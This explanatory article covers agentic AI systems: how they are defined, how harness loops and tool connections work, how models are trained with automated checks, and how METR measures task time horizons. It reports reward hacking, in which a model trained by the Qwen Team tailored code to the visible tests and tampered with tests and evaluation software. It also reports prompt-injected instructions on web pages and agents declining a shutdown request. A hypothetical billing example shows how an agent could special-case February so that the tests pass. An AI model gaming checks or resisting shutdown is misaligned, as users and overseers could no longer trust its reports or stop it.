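# Agentic AI systems: how they pursue goals, where they are used, and the risk of losing control of them

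## What makes an AI system an agent

An agentic AI system is software that takes a goal from a person and works toward it over many steps, choosing its own actions. In the systems that people now call agents, a language model chooses the actions. The first version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, could only answer a message and wait for the next one. Current systems can run programs, edit files, send emails and fill in forms, and some work for hours between instructions. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview for the French data protection authority, traces the idea back to Shakey, a 1960s robot that could move around on its own.

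### The parts of an agent

*Trustworthy agents in practice*, a policy post from Claude's developer, Anthropic, gives the example of an employee who asks Claude to submit the receipts from a business trip. Claude reads each receipt photo, extracts the amount and vendor, picks a category and files the claim through the employer's expense software. If the software flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may pause and ask whether to check the expense policy on the shared drive before trying again.

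An AI agent is built around a *model*, a trained neural network that reads text or images and produces the next output. A model has no memory from one call to the next, according to Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), and it stops once it has answered. An agent therefore also needs a *harness*, the ordinary software around the model that runs it repeatedly, manages its memory and ends the run. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, is a harness around Claude. Many engineers call the harness a scaffold, though some use that word only for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from.

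The model acts through *tool calls*, which are structured requests that the harness carries out. In the expenses case, a tool call names the "submit claim" function and supplies an amount, a date and a vendor. Because the model never touches the expense software directly, the harness can also block a request. An *agent* is the whole system, a model in a loop with tools, which chooses its own next action in pursuit of a goal until it stops or someone stops it.

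Many models write out their reasoning before they act. In this *chain of thought*, a model might write that the hotel claim failed because of a cap, so it should find the policy document first. The chain of thought helps anyone checking the agent's work, but it may not fully reflect how the model reached its decision. A *sandbox* is an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting other systems. One example is a copy of the expense database, where false claims would cost no one any money. *Autonomy* is how much the agent may do without a person deciding or approving. An employer might let it file taxi receipts without asking but require approval for anything over a hundred dollars.

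### Competing definitions

The computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrasses agent researchers just as "what is intelligence?" embarrasses other AI researchers. Wooldridge and Jennings repeated the remark in *Intelligent agents* (1995), then listed four properties that they considered fairly uncontentious. An agent operates without direct human intervention, communicates with other agents or with people, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals.

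Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a sharper distinction between agents and ordinary programs. They reviewed about a dozen existing definitions and could not be sure that some of them excluded a payroll program. Under their own definition, an agent is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and affects through its actions what it will sense later. A payroll program does not qualify because its output does not normally change what it reads next, and because it runs once and then stops until somebody runs it again. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a thermostat does qualify, and conceded that their class of agents was probably too large to be useful without further restrictions.

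Thirty years later, in a February 2026 working paper, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, tried again to define an agent. The OECD's summary of the paper, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy, use tools as needed to reach specific goals, and adapt when inputs and circumstances change. The OECD treats "agentic AI" as a separate term, which generally means several coordinated agents that break up a task, collaborate, and pursue complex objectives over long periods with little human supervision.

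Anthropic defines an agent more narrowly in terms of technology, as a model that "directs its own processes and tool use", deciding how to achieve what the user wants instead of following a fixed script. The company used a looser definition for the statistics in its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), counting any AI system with tools that let it take actions. It did so partly because it can see its customers' tool calls but little of the systems that make them.

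All of these definitions include a goal, actions that affect the surroundings, and some independence from people. They differ on whether an agent needs a language model. Franklin and Graesser's definition covers robots and bacteria, while Anthropic's requires a language model, as does the one adopted by Spain's data protection authority. They also differ on whether "agentic" implies more than one agent. The OECD reserves the word for teams of agents, the European Commission notes only that people sometimes use it that way, and CIANum, a French advisory body, makes no such distinction. People in industry use "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably, a habit that the OECD paper criticises, according to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*. This looser usage does little harm, since a single agent that works unsupervised for hours raises most of the same questions of control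 as a team does.

The disagreement is a bigger problem for regulators, because a definition decides which systems a rule covers. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compared eleven regulatory and industry definitions with the designs of six leading developers and reported technical inaccuracies in every definition. For the systems now in use, the most workable test is probably whether the model chooses each step based on the result of the last one. A system that does this is an agent, while one that follows a sequence fixed in advance by a programmer is automation.

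### Five cases

A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent because it senses the temperature, acts on it, and so changes what it senses next. It contains no model and makes no choices, since its designer set the response to every reading. PPC Land reports that the OECD paper uses a thermostat as an example of something that operates independently but cannot reason about goals.

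A fixed script that calls a model is harder to classify than it looks. Suppose a program runs every night, collects the day's customer emails, sends each one to a model to label as "complaint" or "question", and files it accordingly. However good the model is, it makes only one decision about each email, at a point the programmer chose, and receives no information about the result. Darous describes a Hugging Face scale on which a system has the lowest level of agency if a model's output directs a workflow, so the email sorter might just qualify. It is not an agent under Anthropic's definition, and it fails Franklin and Graesser's test for the same reason as the payroll program.

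Whether a chatbot that can search the web is an agent depends on the definition. The model writes a query, the harness runs it, and the results may lead the model to search again, so the model steers a loop. But the searches change nothing outside the conversation. Inria, the French computing institute, draws the boundary at autonomy in action rather than mere access to information, and by that criterion this is still a chatbot. A research product that plans its own investigation and runs forty searches before it writes a report has the same tools, but it is much more reasonable to call it an agent. The difference between chatbots and agents is one of degree, and a product's label is a poor guide to where it falls.

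A coding agent is a clear example. It reads a codebase, edits a file, runs the tests, reads the error message and edits again, and no programmer specified that sequence in advance. It also changes something outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of a flight-booking agent. The agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the database.

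Agents can also work as a team, in which one agent, often called an orchestrator, splits a project into pieces and hands each to a sub-agent. Hugging Face distinguishes sub-agents from tools because a sub-agent can itself reason, use tools and call further sub-agents. Such a team counts as agentic AI by everyone's definition, and it is also fair to call it one agent. Franklin and Graesser described an earlier example, Sumpy, a program that used four sub-agents to look after a file system. One of the four put the others to sleep when the computer was busy. They called Sumpy both an agent and a multi-agent system.

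### Capability, autonomy and reach

People tend to conflate three properties when they argue about how "powerful" an agent is. Capability is what the agent can do when it tries. Autonomy is what it is allowed to do without being asked. The reach of its actions is what it can change, which depends mostly on its tools and the systems they connect to.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, give a neat illustration. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run in the background all day with nobody watching, so its autonomy is high and its reach is tiny. An agent with a web browser, a code interpreter and a file system can stop for its user's opinion at every turn, and then the position is reversed. (Feng and colleagues call the property that comes with tools "agency". The OECD uses that word for a system's capacity to form goals of its own, which is something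 else.)

Anthropic's usage data from late 2025 and early 2026 show that more autonomous actions are not always riskier. The company had Claude rate nearly a million of its customers' tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for the harm an error could do. Automated checks on whether a computer system was healthy scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory scored 2.9 and 4.8. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. These are a model's judgements about one company's traffic, and Anthropic could not tell which actions were simulations, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The pattern is more believable, since people have good reason to supervise dangerous work more closely.

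An agent's autonomy can also change while its skill stays the same. Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default. Newer users turned this off entirely in about 20% of sessions, and users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It notes that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded half the time on test tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one in a thousand uninterrupted stretches of work lasted longer than about 42 minutes. This comparison is weaker than it seems, as Anthropic admits, because the five hours are human working time on tests with no real consequences, while the 42 minutes are machine time on real work.

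Researchers disagree about whether an agent's autonomy is separate from its capability. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, cites work by Morris and colleagues in which higher levels of autonomy become available as capability progresses. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is instead a design decision: a capable agent can consult its user before every action, and a less capable one can run alone on a simple job. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for companies, takes a middle position, in which an assessment of capability informs the permitted level of autonomy but doesn't determine it. That seems right, but a better model can extend an agent's reach even when nobody has changed its permissions. For example, an agent whose only tool is a command line can do more with it if its model is better.

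Feng and colleagues define five levels of agent autonomy by the role left to the user. To show that the levels do not depend on the agent's skill, they keep the model, tools and computer the same and, at each level, ask the agent to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | What the user can still do |
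|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises a report on demand, completes lines of code | Plans and runs everything |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user analyses the data | Edit the plan, take over any task |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for advice on direction and sources | Comment, pause, request changes |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone, asking only for logins, help when stuck, or sign-off on consequential steps | Approve or reject |
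| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with its own data analysis | Read the logs, press an emergency off-switch |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the scale that engineers use for self-driving cars. The adapted scale runs from a system that can do a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight, so its lower steps measure capability and its top step measures supervision as well. The scale by Feng and colleagues separates the two more cleanly, but they have trouble measuring it. They propose to run an agent alone on a set of tasks and then add human help, one level at a time, until it passes. An agent that needs less help will score as more autonomous, so the test also measures capability.

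Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another agent. A sub-agent can therefore be classed as level 4, requesting approval for each consequential step, even if the orchestrator approves those requests and no person sees them.

### What it means for an agent to have a goal

People say that an agent "wants" to finish a job or "tries" to get round an obstacle. The philosopher Daniel Dennett offered a way to talk like this without first settling what goes on inside the agent. He used the term "intentional system" for anything whose behaviour we can predict by assuming it has beliefs, desires and some good sense. Wooldridge and Jennings applied this idea to software and addressed the objection that it covers too many things. They borrow an example from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, who described a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want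 it to. This description is consistent but useless, because we understand the switch well enough to explain it more simply. Wooldridge and Jennings therefore keep the word "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description needs the language of belief and desire.

Language models easily meet that condition. Their developers can inspect every number in the network but generally cannot use those numbers to work out what the model will do about a rejected hotel bill. If they assume it is trying to get the claim accepted, they can predict that it will look up the cap, correct the category or ask for an exception, and that it will try something else if the shared drive is down. In this sense, an agent has a goal when its behaviour keeps moving toward the same outcome as circumstances change. Whether it experiences anything is a separate question. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that some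 people deny artificial agents can form true intentions, and they use "intention" only for whatever gives rise to an action.

An agent's goal can come from someone else. Franklin and Graesser's phrase "its own agenda" includes goals that a designer built in. For an agent built on a language model, part of the agenda is in the prompt ("submit these receipts") and in the harness's standing instructions ("flag anything over a hundred dollars"). A user can read and quickly change that part.

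The rest is a tendency the model acquired in training. In machine learning that trains systems by reward, a *policy* is the probability of each possible action in each situation. Hugging Face notes that an agent's policy lies partly in the model's learned weights and partly in the agent's prompts, tools and memory. Anthropic, for instance, trains Claude by rewarding it for pausing in ambiguous situations instead of making assumptions. In use, Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic cautions that product features may affect this.

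Training can also produce unwanted dispositions in the same way. If the reward for a coding task depends only on whether the tests pass, the model may learn to make tests pass whether or not the code works, and it will carry that tendency into jobs where the user asked for working software. Developers call this kind of conflict between a model's disposition and the user's intention misalignment. Reading the prompt will not reveal it, because the prompt is the same whether or not the model is misaligned.

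## How an agent works toward a goal step by step

A model's training ends before any user gives it a job, so the prompt has to supply everything it learns about that job, from the goal to the latest error message. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, puts a prompt together. Standing instructions and tool descriptions come first, followed by the agent's permissions and working folder, and then the user's request.

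### The loop

The harness sends the prompt to the model, which replies with a message, a tool call, or both. If there is a tool call, the harness carries it out, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. In outline:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + goal
repeat:
    reply = model(context)          # may include reasoning
    add reply to context
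    if reply has no tool call:
        show reply to the user and stop
    for each tool call in reply:
        if the permissions allow it:
            result = run the tool call
        else:
            result = "permission denied"
        add result to context
    if steps or spending exceed the limit:
        stop
    if context is almost full:
        context = shorten(context)
```

The loop normally ends when the model replies without asking for a tool. That reply may be a question for the user, so the loop can end with the task unfinished. In GitHub's description of its Copilot agent, the model likewise decides whether to continue, and the surrounding program runs the tools. Developers can also set limits on the loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* lists a maximum number of rounds and a maximum spend, neither of which applies unless the developer sets it.

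The loop continues after a tool call is refused. The model receives the refusal as the result of its request and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Most users want it to try a different approach when a file has moved, but this is less welcome when someone blocked the action on purpose.

Because the model retains nothing between calls, the harness resends the whole history at every step. If each step adds k words, then over n steps it sends k(1 + 2 + … + n) words, or roughly kn²/2. Providers avoid most of the repeated computation by storing the results for the part of the prompt that has not changed. Bolin says this is why Codex adds new information at the end of the prompt where it can and leaves the earlier text unchanged.

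### From ReAct to the agents of 2026

The loop goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), short for "reasoning and acting". Language models at the time could reason in writing without looking anything up, or act without writing down any reasoning. *ReAct* combined the two. At each step, an agent chooses from a set of actions based on its context, the sequence of everything it has observed and done so far. *ReAct* added every possible piece of language to this set, and an action of this kind is called a "thought". A thought changes nothing in the outside world and brings back no observation, but it joins the context and so influences the next choice.

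Yao and colleagues did no further training for their main experiments. They prompted PaLM-540B, a Google model, with a handful of worked examples, each written by a person as a series of thoughts, actions and observations. For question answering, the model could fetch the start of a Wikipedia page, find the next sentence containing a phrase, or submit an answer. With ReAct, the model judged 60.9% of claims correctly on a fact-checking test, against 56.3% when it reasoned without Wikipedia. On questions that required combining several articles, it did slightly worse with ReAct, at 27.4% against 29.4%. In a sample of failures labelled by hand, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without Wikipedia and none of those with ReAct. But 47% of the ReAct failures were reasoning errors, which included getting stuck repeating the same step. The researchers stopped runs after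 five or seven steps because further steps did not help.

ReAct also beat purpose-trained systems by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text-based game about household tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed that such gains came from mixing reasoning with action. It found that they came from worked examples that closely resembled the task, and that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could hurt performance.

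That criticism has less force against the agents of 2026, because developers now train models to work in the loop instead of showing them examples. Yao and colleagues had suggested adding reinforcement learning. The tools are also much more general. An agent with a command line can run almost any program, and Bolin notes that it might make hundreds of tool calls before it replies to the user. One change makes agents harder to supervise. Yao and colleagues promoted ReAct partly because a person could read the model's thoughts and correct them by editing the text, whereas Codex receives a summary of the model's reasoning and an encrypted version that only OpenAI's servers can read.

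### A failing test in a billing program

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent that one test in a billing program is failing and asks it to fix the problem. The program charges customers who join partway through a month for the days that remain. The agent can read and edit files and run commands.

1. The agent runs all 42 tests. One fails: the program charged $26.13 where the test expects $28.00.
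2. It reads the test. A customer joins a $56-a-month plan on 15 February and should pay for 14 of the month's 28 days, which is half the price.
3. It searches the code for the function that counts the remaining days and reads it. The function subtracts 15 February from 1 March and gets 14.
4. It reasons, wrongly, that the count leaves out the day the customer joined. It edits the function to add one day.
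5. It runs the failing test again, and the test passes. The program now charges for 15 days and arrives at exactly $28.00 by coincidence.
6. It runs all 42 tests. A test for April, which passed before, now fails. A customer who joins a $60 plan on 16 April pays $32 instead of $30.
7. **Here the agent could pass every test without fixing the fault.** It could add the extra day only when the month is February. All 42 tests would pass, and a customer who joined the $56 plan on 1 February would pay $54.13 for a full month.
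8. Instead, it undoes its edit and prints the numbers behind both charges. The daily price for February is $1.87, when it should be $2.00. It traces this to a second file, which divides every monthly price by 30.
9. It replaces the 30 with the number of days in the month and runs the tests. All 42 pass. It adds a test for March, which has 31 days.
10. It sends a message explaining the change and makes no tool call, so the loop ends.

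The agent's first edit was an honest mistake. If it had stopped after rerunning the one failing test, it could have truthfully reported that the test now passed. The February exception would be harder to excuse, because by then the agent had evidence that its explanation was wrong. Someone who saw only the 42 original results could not tell the exception from the real repair.

### Working past the context window

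The billing job would fit comfortably in a model's *context window*, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, but longer jobs do not. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) gives the example of a research agent that compares animals used in studies of ageing. Its eight source documents total about 329,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) before the agent has written anything. Performance suffers well before the window is full, because models recall information less accurately as the context grows.

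The usual remedy is compaction, in which a model summarises the conversation and the agent continues from the summary. When a developer turns this on in Anthropic's service, it happens at 150,000 tokens by default. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit specific instructions from early in the conversation. If the developer's first message to the billing agent had included "never edit the existing tests", that rule could disappear halfway through a long session. Anthropic advises developers to put lasting rules in a file that the harness inserts into every request. In Codex, part of the compacted history is encrypted, so a user cannot fully check what the model has kept.

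A less drastic fix is to delete old tool results and keep only a record of each call. If the agent needs a file again, it can reopen it. He considers this one of the safest ways to recover space, though it doesn't shorten long discussions.

An agent can also keep notes in files outside the context and read them when it resumes. A research agent might record that the killifish has the shortest life of any vertebrate, so it doesn't have to work this out again the next day. In retrieval, the agent similarly leaves most material outside the context and searches for what it needs, as the billing agent did when it looked for one function instead of reading the whole program.

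Anthropic has also tried a harness, described by InfoQ (2026), in which an agent writes a structured handoff document and a new agent with an empty context continues from it. One reason was that Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, tended to end its work too early as it approached its context limit. The company cautions that such workarounds can become outdated as models improve.

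### Connecting tools

An agent that needs a company's invoices or calendar has to connect to the systems that hold them. Most developers now do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for tool calls that Anthropic introduced in 2024, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A company that writes one MCP server for its invoicing system can connect that system to any agent that supports the format.

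The Model Context Protocol documentation divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the application that contains the agent. It controls what the agent may connect to and runs a separate client for each connection. Each server offers a set of tools and should receive only the information it needs, so an invoicing server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into the calendar server.

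A tool call under this protocol is a short message. An example in the announcement of the latest version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) calls a tool named "search" with the argument "otters". Since that version came out in July, each request has carried everything the server needs to interpret it, so a company can run many copies of a server and let any of them answer. A server can also reply that it needs something from the user first, such as confirmation before it deletes data. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 950 servers in Claude's directory, with millions of daily users.

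These connections can bypass other protections. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the command-line tool that comes with Codex, and that tools from MCP servers must enforce their own limits. An agent that cannot write outside one folder on a laptop may still be able to change a customer database through an MCP server.

For software with no connector, an agent can operate the screen as a person would. The harness takes a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a left click at a given position, and the harness performs the click and returns a new screenshot. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* describes 17 such actions, which Claude can request in batches. The harness runs each batch in order and should stop at the first failure, because otherwise text meant for a search box could end up somewhere else. If a person has to approve important actions, Anthropic recommends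 checking before each one, since a single batch could complete a purchase. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model instead write short programs to control the screen, which can combine many actions in one tool call. Google's *Computer use* covers phones as well as browsers and desktops.

Anything on the screen becomes part of an agent's context, including text written by strangers. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude will sometimes follow instructions it finds on a web page even when they conflict with the user's. Anthropic has trained Claude to resist such instructions and scans screenshots for them, but still advises developers not to give Claude access to passwords and other sensitive data.

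### Dividing work among sub-agents

A lead agent uses a sub-agent much like any other tool. The lead describes a subtask, the harness starts a second loop with an empty conversation, and the sub-agent's final message comes back as the result of the tool call. The billing agent could have asked a sub-agent to find every place where the program assumes a 30-day month. The sub-agent might read forty files and return three line numbers, and only those line numbers would take up space in the lead's context. The drawback is that the lead doesn't see how the sub-agent found them.

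Willison (2026) listed seven coding products that supported sub-agents by March. OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends running them in parallel for jobs that are mostly reading, and urges more care when several agents edit code at once, because their changes can conflict. Some harnesses give agents permanent roles. InfoQ describes one with a planner, a generator that builds the software and an evaluator that judges the result.

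Anthropic is also experimenting with looser teams, which it describes in *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*. A lead creates a shared list of tasks, and "teammates" claim tasks from it. The software locks the list so that two teammates cannot take the same task, and it holds back any task that depends on unfinished work. Teammates can message each other without going through the lead. A team costs considerably more than a single session because every teammate is a separate copy of Claude with its own context.

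Some agents can form such a group without being asked. When Claude's team feature is on, it may start teammates that the user did not request. ChatGPT can hand work to sub-agents unprompted at its highest setting, called Ultra, while at other settings OpenAI tells users to ask for them explicitly. A Claude teammate in planning mode submits its plan to the lead, but Claude Code approves the plan automatically, without the lead reviewing it. Ordinary permission checks still apply when the teammate edits files or runs commands. A teammate can also decline the lead's request to shut down and explain why, but the user can stop it with a keystroke.

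### Training on tasks with automatic checks

Developers teach models to work in these loops through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task in a sandbox, a program scores the result, and the training process adjusts the network so that the actions in high-scoring attempts become more likely. Programming suits this method because tests can score the results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a very simple scoring function, which runs the tests on a piece of code and returns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail or take too long.

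Training requires many such tasks. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes how the team makes them for Alibaba's Qwen models from repairs that programmers have published on the code-sharing site GitHub. An automated process separates each repair from its tests and restores the faulty code. It keeps the task only if the tests fail on the faulty version and pass on the repaired one. The agent then has to write its own repair.

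A common way to turn scores into training is GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, which both *CodeMidas* (2026) and *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) use for coding models. The model makes a group of attempts at the same task. In the usual form of GRPO, an attempt with reward r receives the weight

(r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, and each success gets a weight of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training makes every step of a successful attempt more likely, including the mistakes, and every step of a failed attempt less likely. If all eight fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

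This scoring favours persistence. An agent that gave up on the billing program when the April test failed would score 0, the same as one that never opened a file, while an agent that tried something else might score 1. On hard tasks, many successful attempts will therefore contain an error followed by another try, and training makes that sequence more common. *Beyond the Verdict* also gives zero to attempts that run out of tokens, which adds pressure to succeed quickly. The link to persistence is inferred from how the reward works, not from an experiment that isolated it, but a pass-or-fail reward seems unlikely to have the opposite effect. Such a reward also gives no credit for reporting that a task is impossible or for stopping to ask a question, so developers have to reward those separately, as Anthropic does when it trains Claude to pause in ambiguous situations.

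The same calculation reinforces any attempt the checker accepts. If one of the two successful attempts at the billing task used the February exception and the other corrected the daily price, both would score 1 and training would reinforce them equally. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* that a model can pass its tests and still be wrong on inputs the tests do not cover. Developers call it reward hacking when a model gets a high score in a way they did not intend. Tests can also reject correct solutions. The Qwen Team found some that required a spelling mistake from the original code, so a correct repair would score 0.

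The Qwen Team also reviewed what one of its models did during training. In 30% of attempts the model tailored its code to the tests it could see, in about 8% it tampered with the software that ran the evaluation, and in about 4% it tampered with the tests. These attempts succeeded less often than average, in an environment that the team had already secured against obvious tricks. In another 4% of attempts the model looked for an existing solution, and 72% of these succeeded, against 60% overall. The correlations are weak, and a model may be more likely to cheat on hard tasks, so the figures do not measure how much each trick helped. But because looking for existing solutions went with more success, the reward could have strengthened that habit. After the team filtered out badly specified tasks and began monitoring how the model reached its answers, the share of tasks it solved by such shortcuts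 fell from 28.6% to 0.6% across three sets of test problems, and the share it solved legitimately rose from 40% to 61%.

A reward can also rise while the skill it should measure stays the same. *Beyond the Verdict* reports a trial run in which a model learned to judge whether programs were correct. About 85% of the training programs were faulty, so the model could score well by mostly answering "faulty" without testing anything. Its reward rose during training, but its accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The final design also rewarded the model for finding an input that made a faulty program fail.

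Ma and colleagues replaced tests with a program verifier, which checks that code meets a formal specification for every possible input. They had to add an audit that rejects any attempt to alter the specification or to assume what the model was supposed to prove. On problems outside the training set, the models' success rate on one benchmark rose from 66.1% to 93.5%. For the billing program, a specification could state that the charge equals the monthly price multiplied by the days remaining and divided by the days in the month. The verifier would reject the February exception. But somebody still has to write the specification, and if they assumed that every month has 30 days, the verifier would accept the original fault.

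## How long a task agents can finish, and how reliably

The automatic checks that developers use in training also let outsiders measure what a finished agent can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports the result as a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what high scores on existing benchmarks meant for real work.

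### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR starts by paying people to do the tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these contractors are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as possible. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR counts it as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate.

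An agent then attempts each task six times, up to a limit on tokens and time. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length. One way to write the curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human expert needs, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is 1/2. Setting P to 0.8 gives t = h / 4^(1/β), which is the 80% horizon. Suppose that h is 320 minutes and β is 1. The agent would then succeed four times out of five on tasks of 80 minutes, and 99 times out of 100 on tasks of about three minutes.

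METR publishes the 50% and 80% horizons but not the 99% horizon. Measuring the 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* argues that the 80% horizon is more useful than the 50% horizon for deciding how much work to give an agent without reviewing it.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent can also run all night on something it never finishes. METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could each do one. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair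 exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

The horizon also doesn't measure what share of a job an agent can do. The contractors start each task with little or no background, as a new hire would, so a task that takes them eight hours may take an employee who knows the project much less time. The tasks also come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found that horizons grew similarly in other fields, but it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

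### The trend up to November 2026

METR's current public task suite dates from January 2026 and has 228 tasks, up from 170. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* counts 31 that take a person eight hours or more, but only five of those have measured human times, and the rest have estimates. The table combines results from that release with two later figures. Metavert read the first, for Claude Opus 4.5, from METR's data file in October, after METR had corrected a statistical mistake. The second comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* by Cotra (2026), who works at METR.

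| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours | METR |
| o3 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | METR |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | Metavert |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |

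From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew about 200-fold in just under three years, doubling roughly every four and a half months. From 2019 to 2025, it doubled about every seven months. Using the new suite, METR estimates a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The last row of the table shows where the method began to fail. When an agent succeeds at almost every task in a suite, the results give little information about how long a task would have to be before the agent started to fail, so the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from most of a working day to more than a week and a half of work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period up to February, already described the suite as nearly saturated. In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16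 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

METR responded on 20 November with an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about one working week and the current doubling time at roughly 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older seven-month pace. Human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates, so the one-week figure is much less certain than the one-hour figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

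It is still a lot of progress for one year. In January 2026 Cotra's median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too conservative. The newest models may be further ahead. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR based this judgement mainly on one task, which involved speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic.

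### How much the measurements depend on METR's choices

The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis without assuming that the human times are exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. If METR's human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because when half the people who try a task fail, the average time of those who succeed understates its difficulty.

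The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks, which that check did not examine. When METR expanded its suite, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 went from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The testing software also affects the estimates. On the same tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in METR's old software and 78 minutes in its replacement.

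The logistic curve also assumes that making a task ten times longer adds the same amount of difficulty whatever its original length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and re-analysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks. Difficulty was almost constant for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long, and close to METR's straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The best models' horizons passed through this range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the apparent speed-up after 2023 may come from the assumption, though it can't explain the growth from one hour to twelve.

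### How errors compound

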